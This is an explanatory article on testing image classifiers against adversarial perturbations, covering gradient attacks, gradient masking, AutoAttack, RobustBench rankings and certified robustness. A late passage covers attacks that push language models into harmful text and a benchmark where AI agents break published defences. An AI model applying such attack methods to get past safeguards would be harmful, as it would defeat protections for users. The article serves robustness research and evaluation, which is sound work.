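# Testing neural networks for stability under adversarial perturbations, and what the tests show about shortcut features

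## Networks, representations and adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a trained neural network, chosen to alter the network's output as much as possible. A change to an image can be too faint for a person to notice and still make the network give the image a new label, often with high confidence. Work on the effect in deep networks began in 2013 and has mostly concerned image classifiers, but newer kinds of models are also vulnerable. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, altered photographs by at most 1.6% of the brightness range at any pixel. Qwen3-VL, a recent model that answers questions about images, then reported the researchers' chosen object instead of the real one in 38% of the image pairs.

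A decision is stable if no such change alters it. Stability matters for security because attackers may try to fool the network. It also matters for studying what networks learn, since a network that changes its answer over an invisible difference does not seem to have learned what a cow looks like. How justified that suspicion is depends on details of how a classifier works.

### The parts of a classifier

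A neural network classifier takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. For an image, the input x is a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled between 0 and 1. The network processes these numbers in a series of layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The representation of an input at a given layer is the vector of activations that the layer computes from it.

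It helps to cut the network just before its last step. Everything up to the cut is the encoder, which turns the image x into a representation φ(x). What remains is a single linear layer:

scores = W φ(x) + b

The matrix W holds one row of weights per class, and b holds one constant per class. The network chooses the class with the highest score. The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in representation space, though the encoder can make it crooked in pixel space. Engineers also use the split between encoder and final layer in practice, often training one large encoder and then attaching several small final layers, called heads, for different tasks.

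Training adjusts all the weights θ to lower a loss L(θ, x, y), which is large when the network gives the correct label y a low probability. *Improve Adversarial Robustness via Weight Penalization on Classification Layer* (2020) notes that accuracy requires only that a linear layer can separate the classes in the representation φ(x). This requirement does not limit how far φ(x) can move when x changes slightly.

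Training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss with respect to each weight. Carrying the same calculation one step further back gives the gradient with respect to the input, ∇ₓL, which has one number for each pixel value. The number is positive if raising that value slightly would raise the loss and negative if it would lower the loss, and its size is how fast the loss would change. The gradient is exact only for vanishingly small changes, but it is still a good first estimate of which direction to change each value when the changes are somewhat larger. Anyone who has the weights can compute it with about as much computation as one training step.

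### Budgets, norms and threat models

Tests define "small" by setting a budget, ε, which is the largest perturbation allowed, and choosing a norm to measure it. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation δ is the largest change to any single pixel value. The ℓ2 norm is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Ordinary image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 on that scale.

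Most of the experiments use two collections of labelled photographs, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as ship, frog and truck (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). ImageNet had more than 14 million images by 2014 (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014), but most papers use the subset of 1,000 classes from its yearly competition. The usual ℓ∞ budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and the usual ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

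A perturbation can be small in one norm and large in the other. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.031 and an ℓ2 size of 1.74, more than three times the customary ℓ2 budget. Changing one value by 0.5 gives a size of 0.5 in both norms, which is within the ℓ2 budget but about sixteen times the ℓ∞ budget. Neither norm is a good model of human eyesight. Shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel can be a large change in both norms, although the photograph looks almost the same to a person. Researchers use these norms because they are easy to compute, and because a picture changed within these budgets almost always still shows the same thing.

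A norm and a budget are part of a threat model, which specifies what perturbations count and what the attacker knows. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) divides a threat model into assumptions about the adversary's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argues that a claim of robustness needs one even when security is not the motive. Without a threat model, the claim is either impossible to refute or trivial to refute (an attacker free to change anything can substitute a different photograph). In the most common threat model, called white-box, the attacker knows every weight and so can compute gradients. Often there is no real attacker, and the word "attacker" is shorthand for a search for the worst case.

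### Discovery and first explanations

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) tested whether a network that classifies an image correctly also classifies all very similar images correctly, as was natural to assume at the time. Given an image x and a wrong label, they looked for the perturbation of smallest ℓ2 length that made the network assign that label, while keeping every pixel value in its legal range. Solving this exactly is too hard for a deep network, so they approximated the solution with a standard optimiser. For every network they studied and every image they tried, they found a very similar image that the network misclassified. For AlexNet, the best-known ImageNet classifier of the time, the typical change per pixel value was 0.0065, which is less than two steps out of 255.

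They also compared these perturbations with random noise on MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the digits hardly readable, but a network still classified about half of them correctly. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 brought accuracy to zero.

Networks trained on different images also shared some weakness to these perturbations. Szegedy and colleagues split the MNIST training images into two halves, trained a network on each, and tested each network on images perturbed to fool the other. At their original size, the perturbations had little effect across networks. One network misclassified 5.9% of the images perturbed to fool the other, compared with 2.4% of images with equally large noise. When the perturbations were enlarged to a standard deviation of 0.1, the error rate rose to 43%, compared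 with 2.7% for equally large noise.

Szegedy and colleagues guessed that the misclassified images lie in "pockets" of very low probability, scattered so densely that there is one near every real image but so thin that random sampling misses them. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued a year later for something close to the opposite: the networks are too linear. If the loss behaves roughly like a linear function around an image, finding the worst perturbation within an ℓ∞ budget takes no search at all. One moves every pixel value by the full budget, in whichever direction the gradient favours:

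δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL)

This is the fast gradient sign method. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 0.25, which is large but leaves the digits legible to a person, it made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of the test images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong labels. Under the linear account, networks share this weakness because those trained on the same task learn similar weights, so a perturbation direction that causes errors in one is likely to cause errors in another.

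### A linear score worked through

A linear classifier can illustrate this explanation. Its score is the weighted sum of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01, and it outputs "horse" if the score is above zero. The perturbation budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, so each value can change by at most about 0.0314.

The worst perturbation lowers every value that has a positive weight by 0.0314 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each value then contributes 0.01 × 0.0314 = 0.000314 to the fall in the score. Because every contribution lowers the score, the total fall is 3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.96. In general, as Goodfellow and colleagues note, a perturbation with budget ε can change the score by εmn when there are n inputs and the weights have average size m.

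If a coin toss for each value decides whether it moves up or down by the same 0.0314, the contributions are as large as before but mostly cancel because their signs are random. The average effect is zero, and the typical effect (the standard deviation) grows only with the square root of the number of values, to √3,072 × 0.000314 ≈ 0.017.

The two perturbations have the same size at every pixel, and therefore the same ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. They differ only in their signs, yet the worst-case perturbation moves the score 55 times as far as the coin-toss noise typically does. If an image has a score of 0.5, the noise would have to shift the score by 29 standard deviations to change the answer, which will not happen in practice. The worst-case perturbation changes the answer at a little over half its full size.

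Tolerance of random noise is poor evidence of worst-case stability, and the gap between the noise and the adversarial perturbation needed to change a decision widens with the dimension of the input. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for linear classifiers, the random noise needed is about √d times as long as the shortest adversarial perturbation, where d is the number of input values. By the same theorem, the factor is √(d/m) for an attacker who can search only within a randomly chosen subspace of m dimensions. If that subspace has a hundredth of the input's dimensions, the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times the minimum length, whatever the size of the image. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) calculates that the gap between random noise and the shortest adversarial perturbation is at least 15-fold for a particular linear classifier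 with 2,500 input values.

The linear explanation is only partly right. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests it directly. Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning that they divide the input space into regions and apply a different linear function in each. If the linear explanation were literally right, an image and its gradient-sign counterpart would lie in the same region. In practice they lie in different regions, and the path between them crosses more boundaries than a path in a random direction does. This rules out treating a network as one linear function around each image. The part of the explanation worth keeping is the argument about dimension, which this result doesn't contradict: thousands of coordinated changes add up, while thousands of random ones cancel.

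### Training against the worst case

If networks are unstable because training doesn't reward stability, the obvious remedy is to reward it. Adversarial training does this by training a network on inputs perturbed to make it err, with the perturbations updated as the network learns. Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed digits with the gradient sign method and gave altered and unaltered digits equal weight in the loss. The error rate on attacked digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained a network on digits with random changes of the same size at each pixel. Its error rate on attacked digits was 86.2%, so training with noise gave almost no protection against worst-case perturbations, much as the linear example would suggest.

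Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the method its standard form:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximization is an attack, a search for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimization is ordinary training, but on the attacked images. With a budget of zero, the formula reduces to standard training. In practice, the program alternates between the two. For each batch of images, it attacks the current network, computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed images, and updates the weights. Because this changes the network, the program must construct new perturbations for the next batch. Mądry and colleagues ran the attack as several small gradient steps instead of one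 large one.

If the inner maximum is low, the loss stays low under every perturbation within the budget. But an attack finds only a high value of the loss, which may not be the maximum. Adversarial training therefore yields networks that are hard to attack, without proving that they are stable.

Adversarially trained networks have become more robust, but slowly. Two figures describe such a network: clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Robust accuracy measured by running attacks is an upper bound, since a better attack might find more failures. Mądry and colleagues reached a robust accuracy of 46% on CIFAR-10. Nine years later, *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) examined the 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The most robust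 of them on CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 75.28% at 8/255, so it still fails on about a quarter of the test images under a perturbation that is hard to see. Its clean accuracy is 93.6%, nearly six points below the 99.5% of the best network without adversarial training.

### Cows, grass and the question of shortcuts

Networks can also fail without an attacker. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018), in *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, gave photographs of cows to a commercial image-tagging service. For a cow on an alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For cows on a beach, its top five labels included water and beach but no cow. Most photographs of cows have grass in them, so grass is a good predictor of the label "cow" except when the cow is somewhere without grass.

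Three photographs are weak evidence, but the paper's main experiment supports the same conclusion. Beery and colleagues trained a network to identify animals in pictures from fixed wildlife cameras. It mislabelled 19% of the test pictures from cameras used in training and 41% of those from new cameras, which showed the same species against different backgrounds. Modern vision models also have this weakness. Gairola, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Stranger Things*, compared how well five families of these models recognise objects in usual and unusual contexts, and found gaps of 5 to 11 percentage points. The gap was smaller for larger models but did not disappear.

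Grass in this example is a shortcut feature, a property that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when conditions change. The shape of the cow is a core feature, one that determines the label by the meaning of the task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) cautiously suggest that adversarial perturbations reveal the same failure on a finer scale, with faint pixel patterns in place of grass. If an attack changes the prediction but not the content of the image, they write, "something akin to shortcut learning may be occurring". This view is appealing because the cow is still there after the attack, so a decision based on the cow should not have changed.

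The linear example gives some reason to doubt that stability tests show whether a network relies on shortcuts. The figure of 0.96 came from the size of the weights and the number of pixels, and it would have been the same whether the weights traced the outline of a horse or the texture of a field. A classifier can also be stable while relying on a shortcut. One that averages the green values of a photograph and answers "cow" whenever the average is high would be an example. A budget of 8/255 can shift that average by at most 0.031, far too little to make a green pasture pass for sand. This classifier would be stable on nearly every photograph, but it would miss cows on the beach.

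## Measuring stability by attack

Robust accuracy, the figure used above to compare adversarially trained networks, has an exact definition. For a network f, a budget ε and n test images xᵢ with labels yᵢ:

robust accuracy(ε) = (1/n) · #{ i : f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε }

Here # means "the number of", and xᵢ + δ must be a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The zero perturbation is always within the budget, so an image that the network misclassifies without any attack counts as a failure. Robust accuracy equals clean accuracy at a budget of zero and cannot rise as the budget grows.

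One can also leave the budget open and ask how small a perturbation is enough to make the answer wrong:

r(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that f(x + δ) ≠ y

An image counts towards robust accuracy at ε when r(x) is larger than ε. The values of r(x) for all test images therefore determine the robust accuracy at every budget, whereas robust accuracy at 8/255 does not determine how many images would survive 9/255. There is a simple formula for r(x) for the linear horse classifier described earlier, but not for deep networks. In the ℓ∞ norm, the classifier's r(x) is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights, so a score of 0.5 gives 0.5 / 30.72 ≈ 0.016, or about 4/255.

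### Why an attack gives only an upper bound

Testing every perturbation is infeasible. A CIFAR-10 image is normally stored as 3,072 integers, and a budget of 8/255 allows up to 17 settings for each. One image therefore has up to 17^3072 possible versions, a number with 3,780 digits. An attack searches this space for a version that the network gets wrong.

If the search succeeds, the image is certainly not robust, but if it fails, the image may be robust or the search may have been poor. Suppose a network misclassifies 600 of 10,000 test images before any attack, and an attack then fools it on 4,000 more. Its robust accuracy is at most 54%, and could be zero if a better attack would succeed on every remaining image. Attacks that look for the smallest perturbation have the same limitation, since any perturbation they find is at least as long as r(x), the length of the smallest one that works.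 Running a second attack helps because it can lower the estimate but never raise it, since an image counts as robust only if both attacks fail. A lower bound needs a proof, which takes quite different methods.

The error always makes a network look more stable than it is, by an amount that differs from network to network. A finding that one network looks more stable than another but relies on shortcuts just as much is therefore worth little unless the attack worked about equally well on both.

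### Projected gradient descent

Most attacks on image classifiers are versions of projected gradient descent, or PGD, which is also the attack that Mądry and colleagues used inside adversarial training. For an ℓ∞ budget, one step is

xₖ₊₁ = Proj( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)) )

where α is the step size. Despite its name, the attack climbs the loss. It starts from a random point within the budget and computes the gradient of the loss there. It moves every pixel value by α in whichever direction raises the loss. Then comes the projection, Proj, which pulls back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original image or left the legal range. The program repeats this a set number of times, often 20 to 100, and checks whether the network now gives a wrong answer. It may then start again from another random point.

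Suppose a pixel's original value is 100 on the scale of 0 to 255, the budget is 8, the step size is 2, and the random start puts the value at 103. If the gradient stays positive, the value goes to 105, then 107, then 109, which the projection cuts to 108. If the gradient later turns negative because other pixels have changed, the value comes back down. This ability to change direction is the advantage over the fast gradient sign method, which measures the gradient once and changes the pixel by the full budget in one step. In the ℓ2 norm, the attack uses the gradient scaled to a fixed length instead of its signs, and the projection shrinks any perturbation longer than the budget.

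The closely related Carlini–Wagner attack looks for small perturbations instead of working within a fixed size limit. It maximises L(x + δ, y) − λ‖δ‖, which penalises longer perturbations, and searches over the weight λ for the shortest perturbation that still succeeds.

Whoever runs PGD must choose settings such as the step size, the number of steps and the loss function. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that the step size strongly affects the outcome and that the loss usually levels off after a few steps, so using many steps doesn't guarantee a strong attack. The designer of a defence (any method meant to make a network robust) usually chooses these settings when testing it, and has little reason to look for better ones once the defence seems to work.

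### Gradient masking

PGD can also fail completely on a fragile network. Suppose the linear horse classifier gives an image a score of 0.5, and we add a final step that rounds the score to six decimal places. Rounding makes no practical difference to the classifier's decisions, but the score now changes only in tiny jumps, and between jumps the gradient is exactly zero. PGD multiplies the sign of zero by α, so it stays at its random starting point, where the score is still close to 0.5. The test would therefore count the image as robust at 8/255. Yet the perturbation worked out earlier still lowers the score by 0.96, and about half of it is enough to change the classification.

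An attacker can easily get past the rounding, either by deleting it and attacking what is left or by doing without gradients. Changing one pixel value by 8/255 shifts the score by 0.000314, which is 314 rounding steps, so an attacker can find the sign of every weight with 3,072 such trials. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) gives nearly the same example to show that attacks with access to gradients are not always stronger than attacks without it. The paper also describes a real defence that accidentally made its gradients numerically unstable by passing its outputs through log(exp(y)), which mathematically equals y. The defence failed once Tramèr and colleagues removed that step.

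In gradient masking, a network has no gradients that are useful to an attacker, but adversarial perturbations still exist. This was very common in early defences. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, all of which claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of those seven completely and one partially, within the threat model each paper had chosen.

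They found three causes and developed a remedy for each. Some defences contained a step with no usable gradient, such as a filter that cleans up the image before classification. Since the filtered image closely resembles the original, the attacker can run the filter when computing the output but treat it as if it did nothing when computing the gradient. This is a case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which replaces such a step with a smooth approximation in the gradient calculation only. Other defences altered the image or the network at random, so the gradient from one run was a poor guide to the next. Averaging the gradient over many random draws solves this. Defences in the third group ran a network many times in sequence, which made the gradient vanish or explode on the way back. The attackers rewrote the problem in terms of new variables to avoid sending a gradient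 through the whole sequence.

The two defences that did not mask gradients were adversarial training, as proposed by Mądry and colleagues, and a variant of it. Attacks on the first left it with a robust accuracy of 47% on CIFAR-10, and Athalye and colleagues did not invalidate the original claims.

### AutoAttack

Attacking each new defence by hand takes an expert's time. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack as a minimum test that anyone could run without tuning. It consists of four attacks, and the model fails on an image if any of them succeeds.

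The first is APGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size to guard against a badly chosen one. It starts with steps of twice the budget to explore widely. At fixed checkpoints, it halves the step size and resumes from the best point found if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss or if the best loss so far has stopped improving.

The second attack is the same algorithm with a different loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, and its gradient vanishes as p approaches 1. Suppose the scores for three classes are 5, 3 and 1, and the first is correct. Then p is about 0.87 and the gradient is usable. Multiply all the scores by 1,000 and every decision stays the same, but p now differs from 1 by so little that a computer rounds the difference to zero. The gradient becomes zero as well, and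 PGD stops. Croce and Hein therefore use the difference of logits ratio, or DLR (logits are the raw scores z):

DLR = −(z_correct − largest other z) / (largest z − third-largest z)

With scores of 5, 3 and 1, this is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5, and it is still −0.5 after the multiplication. AutoAttack's version of this attack uses a slightly altered formula and targets the nine highest-scoring wrong classes one at a time.

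The third component, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. It also uses gradients, but of the scores rather than the loss, so it can succeed where the loss is flat. The last component, Square Attack, tries up to 5,000 random changes and keeps those that help. It uses no gradients and is included for networks on which gradients are useless to an attacker.

The table shows robust accuracy in per cent for five CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein tested at a budget of 8/255 or the nearly identical 0.031. Each row is named after the network's training method or design.

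| Network | Clean accuracy | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Neural level sets | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 93.79 | 2.06 | 0.53 | 58.13 | 71.43 | 0.26 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 92.80 | 59.09 | 33.61 | 31.19 | 64.22 | 29.35 |
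| k-winners-take-all | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the first network, the three gradient-based attacks give accuracies within half a point of each other, and the gradient-free attack is less effective, as expected when gradients are sound. The level-sets network loses almost no accuracy under the cross-entropy attack but loses half under the others. FAB causes no additional errors in the k-winners-take-all network, while random search reduces its accuracy to 20%. For bilateral adversarial training, accuracy under all the attacks combined is nearly two points lower than under the best single attack, because different attacks succeed on different images.

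Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks from recent papers, leaving out those with random components. Its estimate of accuracy under attack was lower than the published one for 48 of them, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For one MNIST network, the estimate fell from 64.25% to zero. For the 49th network, AutoAttack's estimate was within 0.03 points of the published one, which had used 180 restarts. Some of the overestimates came from papers that had tried to follow the guidelines in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*.

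### Attacks fitted to the network

A fixed set of attacks can't cover every defence design. An adaptive attack is built for a particular defence by somebody who knows how it works. Athalye and colleagues had argued for such attacks, and researchers took the advice. By Tramèr and colleagues' count, the share of defences whose designers tested them adaptively rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020.

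Adaptive evaluation helped less than one would hope. Tramèr and colleagues chose 13 defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had been evaluated adaptively, and circumvented every one using existing techniques. They thought the designers had often reused an attack that had succeeded against an earlier defence, without working out what attack their own defence required.

The k-winners-take-all network is the most instructive case, because its designers masked the gradients on purpose. Each layer passes on only its k largest activations and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations are largest, and the scores jump. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the scores along a random direction and found flat stretches separated by sudden jumps, all within a 0.1% change to the input. A gradient describes only one flat stretch, so they averaged the gradient over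 20,000 random points around the image to smooth out the jumps, and took 100 steps using these averages. This attack reduced the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained version from the 50.0% its designers had claimed to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone does far better, so the defence had made the network less robust.

Another of the 13 tried to detect attacks instead of resisting them. It added noise to each image and rejected the image if the scores changed too much. Its designers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacked images. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that standard attacks produce images with odd scores. PGD makes the network far too confident, and smallest-perturbation attacks stop right at the boundary, where noise easily changes the decision. They instead perturbed each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph of another class. The simpler version of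 the detector then caught 17% of attacked images. When they also averaged over the noise, it caught none, though it rejected some untouched images by mistake.

AutoAttack can greatly overestimate a network's robustness. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) placed a small image-cleaning network in front of an existing classifier and trained only the new part, using a small learning rate and at most one pass through the data. The combined network is fully differentiable, yet its gradients were nearly useless to an attacker. Random search could still fool such a network, but it failed when they combined three of them and chose one at random to answer each query. On CIFAR-10, one such trio, built on adversarially trained classifiers, had 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack but 18.2% under an adaptive attack. AutoAttack prints a warning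 when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues call the warning easy to miss, and the version of AutoAttack recommended for random networks contains only gradient attacks.

### What a sound evaluation checks

Several cheap checks can expose a failing attack, and most of them follow from logic alone. Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs:

- An attack with one step does better than an attack with many, which suggests that the longer search got stuck.
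- An attack without gradients does better than one with them, although the second has strictly more information.
- Accuracy stays above zero however large the budget.
- Random sampling within the budget, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

The k-winners-take-all row in the table shows the second sign, with accuracy of 20.44% under random search and 32.34% under the best gradient attack. The third sign appeared in another defence that Tramèr and colleagues broke. Its designers' attacks could not reduce its accuracy on MNIST to zero even at a budget of 0.5. At that budget an attacker can turn every digit into the same uniform grey square, so any accuracy above chance must be due to a weak attack.

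A careful tester also runs more steps and more restarts until the accuracy estimate stops falling. The original tests of k-winners-take-all used 20 to 40 steps and no restarts, and Tramèr and colleagues note that restarts alone can often lower accuracy by 10% or more. The attack should cover the whole system, including any filter in front of the network. Its loss should be high only when the network is close to a real error, which was not the case for several of the 13 defences. Perturbations borrowed from a different network are not enough, because even the best such attacks usually succeed less than half the time and so can't refute a claim of 50% robust accuracy.

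Passing all of these checks doesn't prove that an evaluation is sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a complete test, even though some masked networks show none of them. Athalye and colleagues had warned that the list might not cover every case. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) addresses the problem more directly, with numerical indicators that help a tester find out why a particular attack failed. I would trust the judgement of someone who has tried hard to break the network more than any of these lists.

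### The standing on RobustBench

RobustBench ranks published networks by robust accuracy, with AutoAttack as the standard test. It excludes networks with random components, which rules out the trick with three networks. A second column gives the best known estimate of robust accuracy, so that results from an attack fitted to a particular network can correct the AutoAttack figure. RobustBench also flags entries for which AutoAttack may be unreliable.

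In April 2026, the top entry on the list for CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 had a clean accuracy of 93.68% and a robust accuracy of 73.71%. It is a large network, adversarially trained on data that included 300 million synthetic images. On the same list, the network of Mądry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04%, and a network with standard training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. It is uncertain how much higher robust accuracy can go. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, cite work that estimates it will plateau near 90%, partly because some attacked images fool people too.

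The second-place entry has a higher AutoAttack score, 75.28%, which Bunzel's survey gives as the figure for the most robust model. It uses MeanSparse, a modification that Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues apply to networks after adversarial training (*MeanSparse*, 2024). For each channel of activations (the outputs of one filter across the image), they compute the mean and standard deviation over the training set. If an activation is within a set fraction of a standard deviation from the mean, they replace it with the mean; they leave the rest unchanged. The idea is that small variations around the mean carry little information about the class, but an attacker can exploit them. Adding MeanSparse to the first-place network raised its AutoAttack score by about 1.5 points while barely reducing its clean accuracy.

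But the operator is flat around the mean, so its gradient there is zero, like that of the rounding step in the horse classifier. Amini and colleagues acknowledge the masking and tested for its effects on a smaller network. Under Square Attack, the modified network still did better than the original. They also wrote an adaptive attack that penalises changes to the activations that the operator would block. With the stronger of two settings, the modified network's robust accuracy fell only from 55.50% to 55.26%, compared with 51.56% for the unmodified network. This is more evidence than many papers offer, but the adaptive attack still followed the network's own gradient, which is zero wherever the operator is flat. Square Attack was also a fairly weak test, since it left the unmodified network at 57.37%, while APGD left it at 49.12%.

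The attack that RobustBench now records uses APGD with BPDA, which replaces the MeanSparse operator with a smooth stand-in when calculating gradients. It lowered the score from 75.28% to 73.10%, and a second MeanSparse entry fell from 72.08% to 68.94%. These drops erased the apparent gain in both cases, since the same networks without the operator score 73.71% and 71.07%. The first drop amounts to about 220 of the 10,000 test images, which is small compared with the collapses of 2018 and 2020 but larger than the gap between many neighbouring entries on the list. Other entries have lost more. A network with a component based on differential equations fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added perturbations computed on the network it was built from, and the k-winners-take-all entry fell from 18.50% to 7.40%.

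The leading scores are therefore good estimates for adversarially trained networks of ordinary design, which have withstood years of attacks, but less reliable ones for networks with unusual components. The 73.71% score is still an upper bound.

### Recent doubts and automated attackers

A high score also applies only to the threat model used in the test. In *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) attacked models that count as robust under AutoAttack. They used the fast gradient sign method, but slightly transformed the perturbation before adding it to the image. The models did well against the ordinary one-step attack but were vulnerable to the altered one. If the altered perturbations stay within the budget, AutoAttack should have found them or others like them, and its scores are too high. If they exceed it, the scores can be correct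 but of little use for predicting how the models will perform against attackers who ignore the budget. Amerehi and Healy lean towards the second reading, and suggest that current defences may generalise poorly beyond their assumed threat models.

Stability is harder to define and measure for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that robustness to small perturbations of images was a "toy" problem with a clear measure of success, and that it remains largely unsolved after a decade. Attacks on language models often try to make the model produce harmful text. There is no agreed budget for such an attack, and whether it has succeeded is a matter of judgement, which researchers often leave to another language model. Text also comes in discrete units, so an attacker can't follow a gradient in small steps as with pixels. Rando and colleagues report that people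 still find stronger attacks than automatic methods do, so an automatic test gives an upper bound on stability that may be too high by a large and unknown amount.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested that conclusion with AI agents, which read code, write programs and run them. The agents were given 51 implementations of published defences and 24 simplified ones from a self-study course. An agent succeeded if it cut a network's accuracy to less than half of its original value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the published defences, breaking 11 of 51 (21%), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the simplified ones, breaking 18 of 24 (75%). These were models of early 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

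Much of the difficulty came from the code. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converted only 31 of the 51 published defences into a form that took in an image and returned scores, and no model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library. People had similar trouble. Carlini and colleagues started from 211 papers with public code and, after a few hours' work on each, could run the defences from only 46.

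## Proving or estimating stability without an attack

An attack can only lower the estimate of a network's robust accuracy. A figure from the other side takes a proof, image by image, that no perturbation within the budget changes the decision. The certified accuracy at a budget ε is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which somebody has such a proof. For one network and one budget,

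certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack

A failed proof is as inconclusive as a failed attack, because the image may be fragile or the method of proof may be too crude to show that it is stable.

Other methods compute a score instead of running an attack or proving a bound. The score usually comes from the network's gradients and tends to be higher for more stable networks. It takes little compute, but the true robust accuracy can be higher or lower than it suggests.

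### A Lipschitz constant and a margin

A function f has the Lipschitz constant K if its output never moves more than K times as far as its input:

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K ‖x − x′‖ for all x and x′

If the sign of f(x) decides between two classes, the decision can't change until the input has moved by at least |f(x)|/K. With more classes, the same argument applies to the chosen class against each rival, and the smallest of the resulting distances counts. Let z₁ and z₂ be the highest and second-highest scores, and let K hold for the difference between any two scores. Then

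certified radius = (z₁ − z₂) / K

The linear horse classifier's ℓ2 constant is the length of its weight vector, 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.554. A score of 0.5 therefore gives a certified radius of 0.5 / 0.554 ≈ 0.90. This is also the exact distance to the boundary, because the classifier is linear.

For deep networks, computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, according to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), so no known method is fast for every network. The usual substitute is the product of the layers' constants, K₁ × K₂ × … × K_L, which is never smaller than the true constant but can be far larger. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two numbers and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has a constant of 2, so the product is 4, but together they change nothing and their true constant is 1. Ten such pairs in a row still change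 nothing, but the product is about a million, so the certified radius would be about a millionth of what it should be.

The remedy is to build networks for which the product is accurate. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. No matrix stretches a direction that the next one shrinks, so the slack in the example cannot arise. An ordinary gradient step would make the matrices non-orthogonal, so they instead multiply each matrix by a small rotation computed from the gradient. Between the matrices, the network shifts some channels by one pixel and takes the absolute value of others. Neither operation can increase a distance, so the whole network has a constant of 1. Their largest version has 2 billion weights, while most earlier systems of this kind had at most 32 million.

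The proof applies to the network itself and holds with certainty. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lipschitz Thinking* that, after training, a certificate takes a single forward pass, the same computation as classifying the image.

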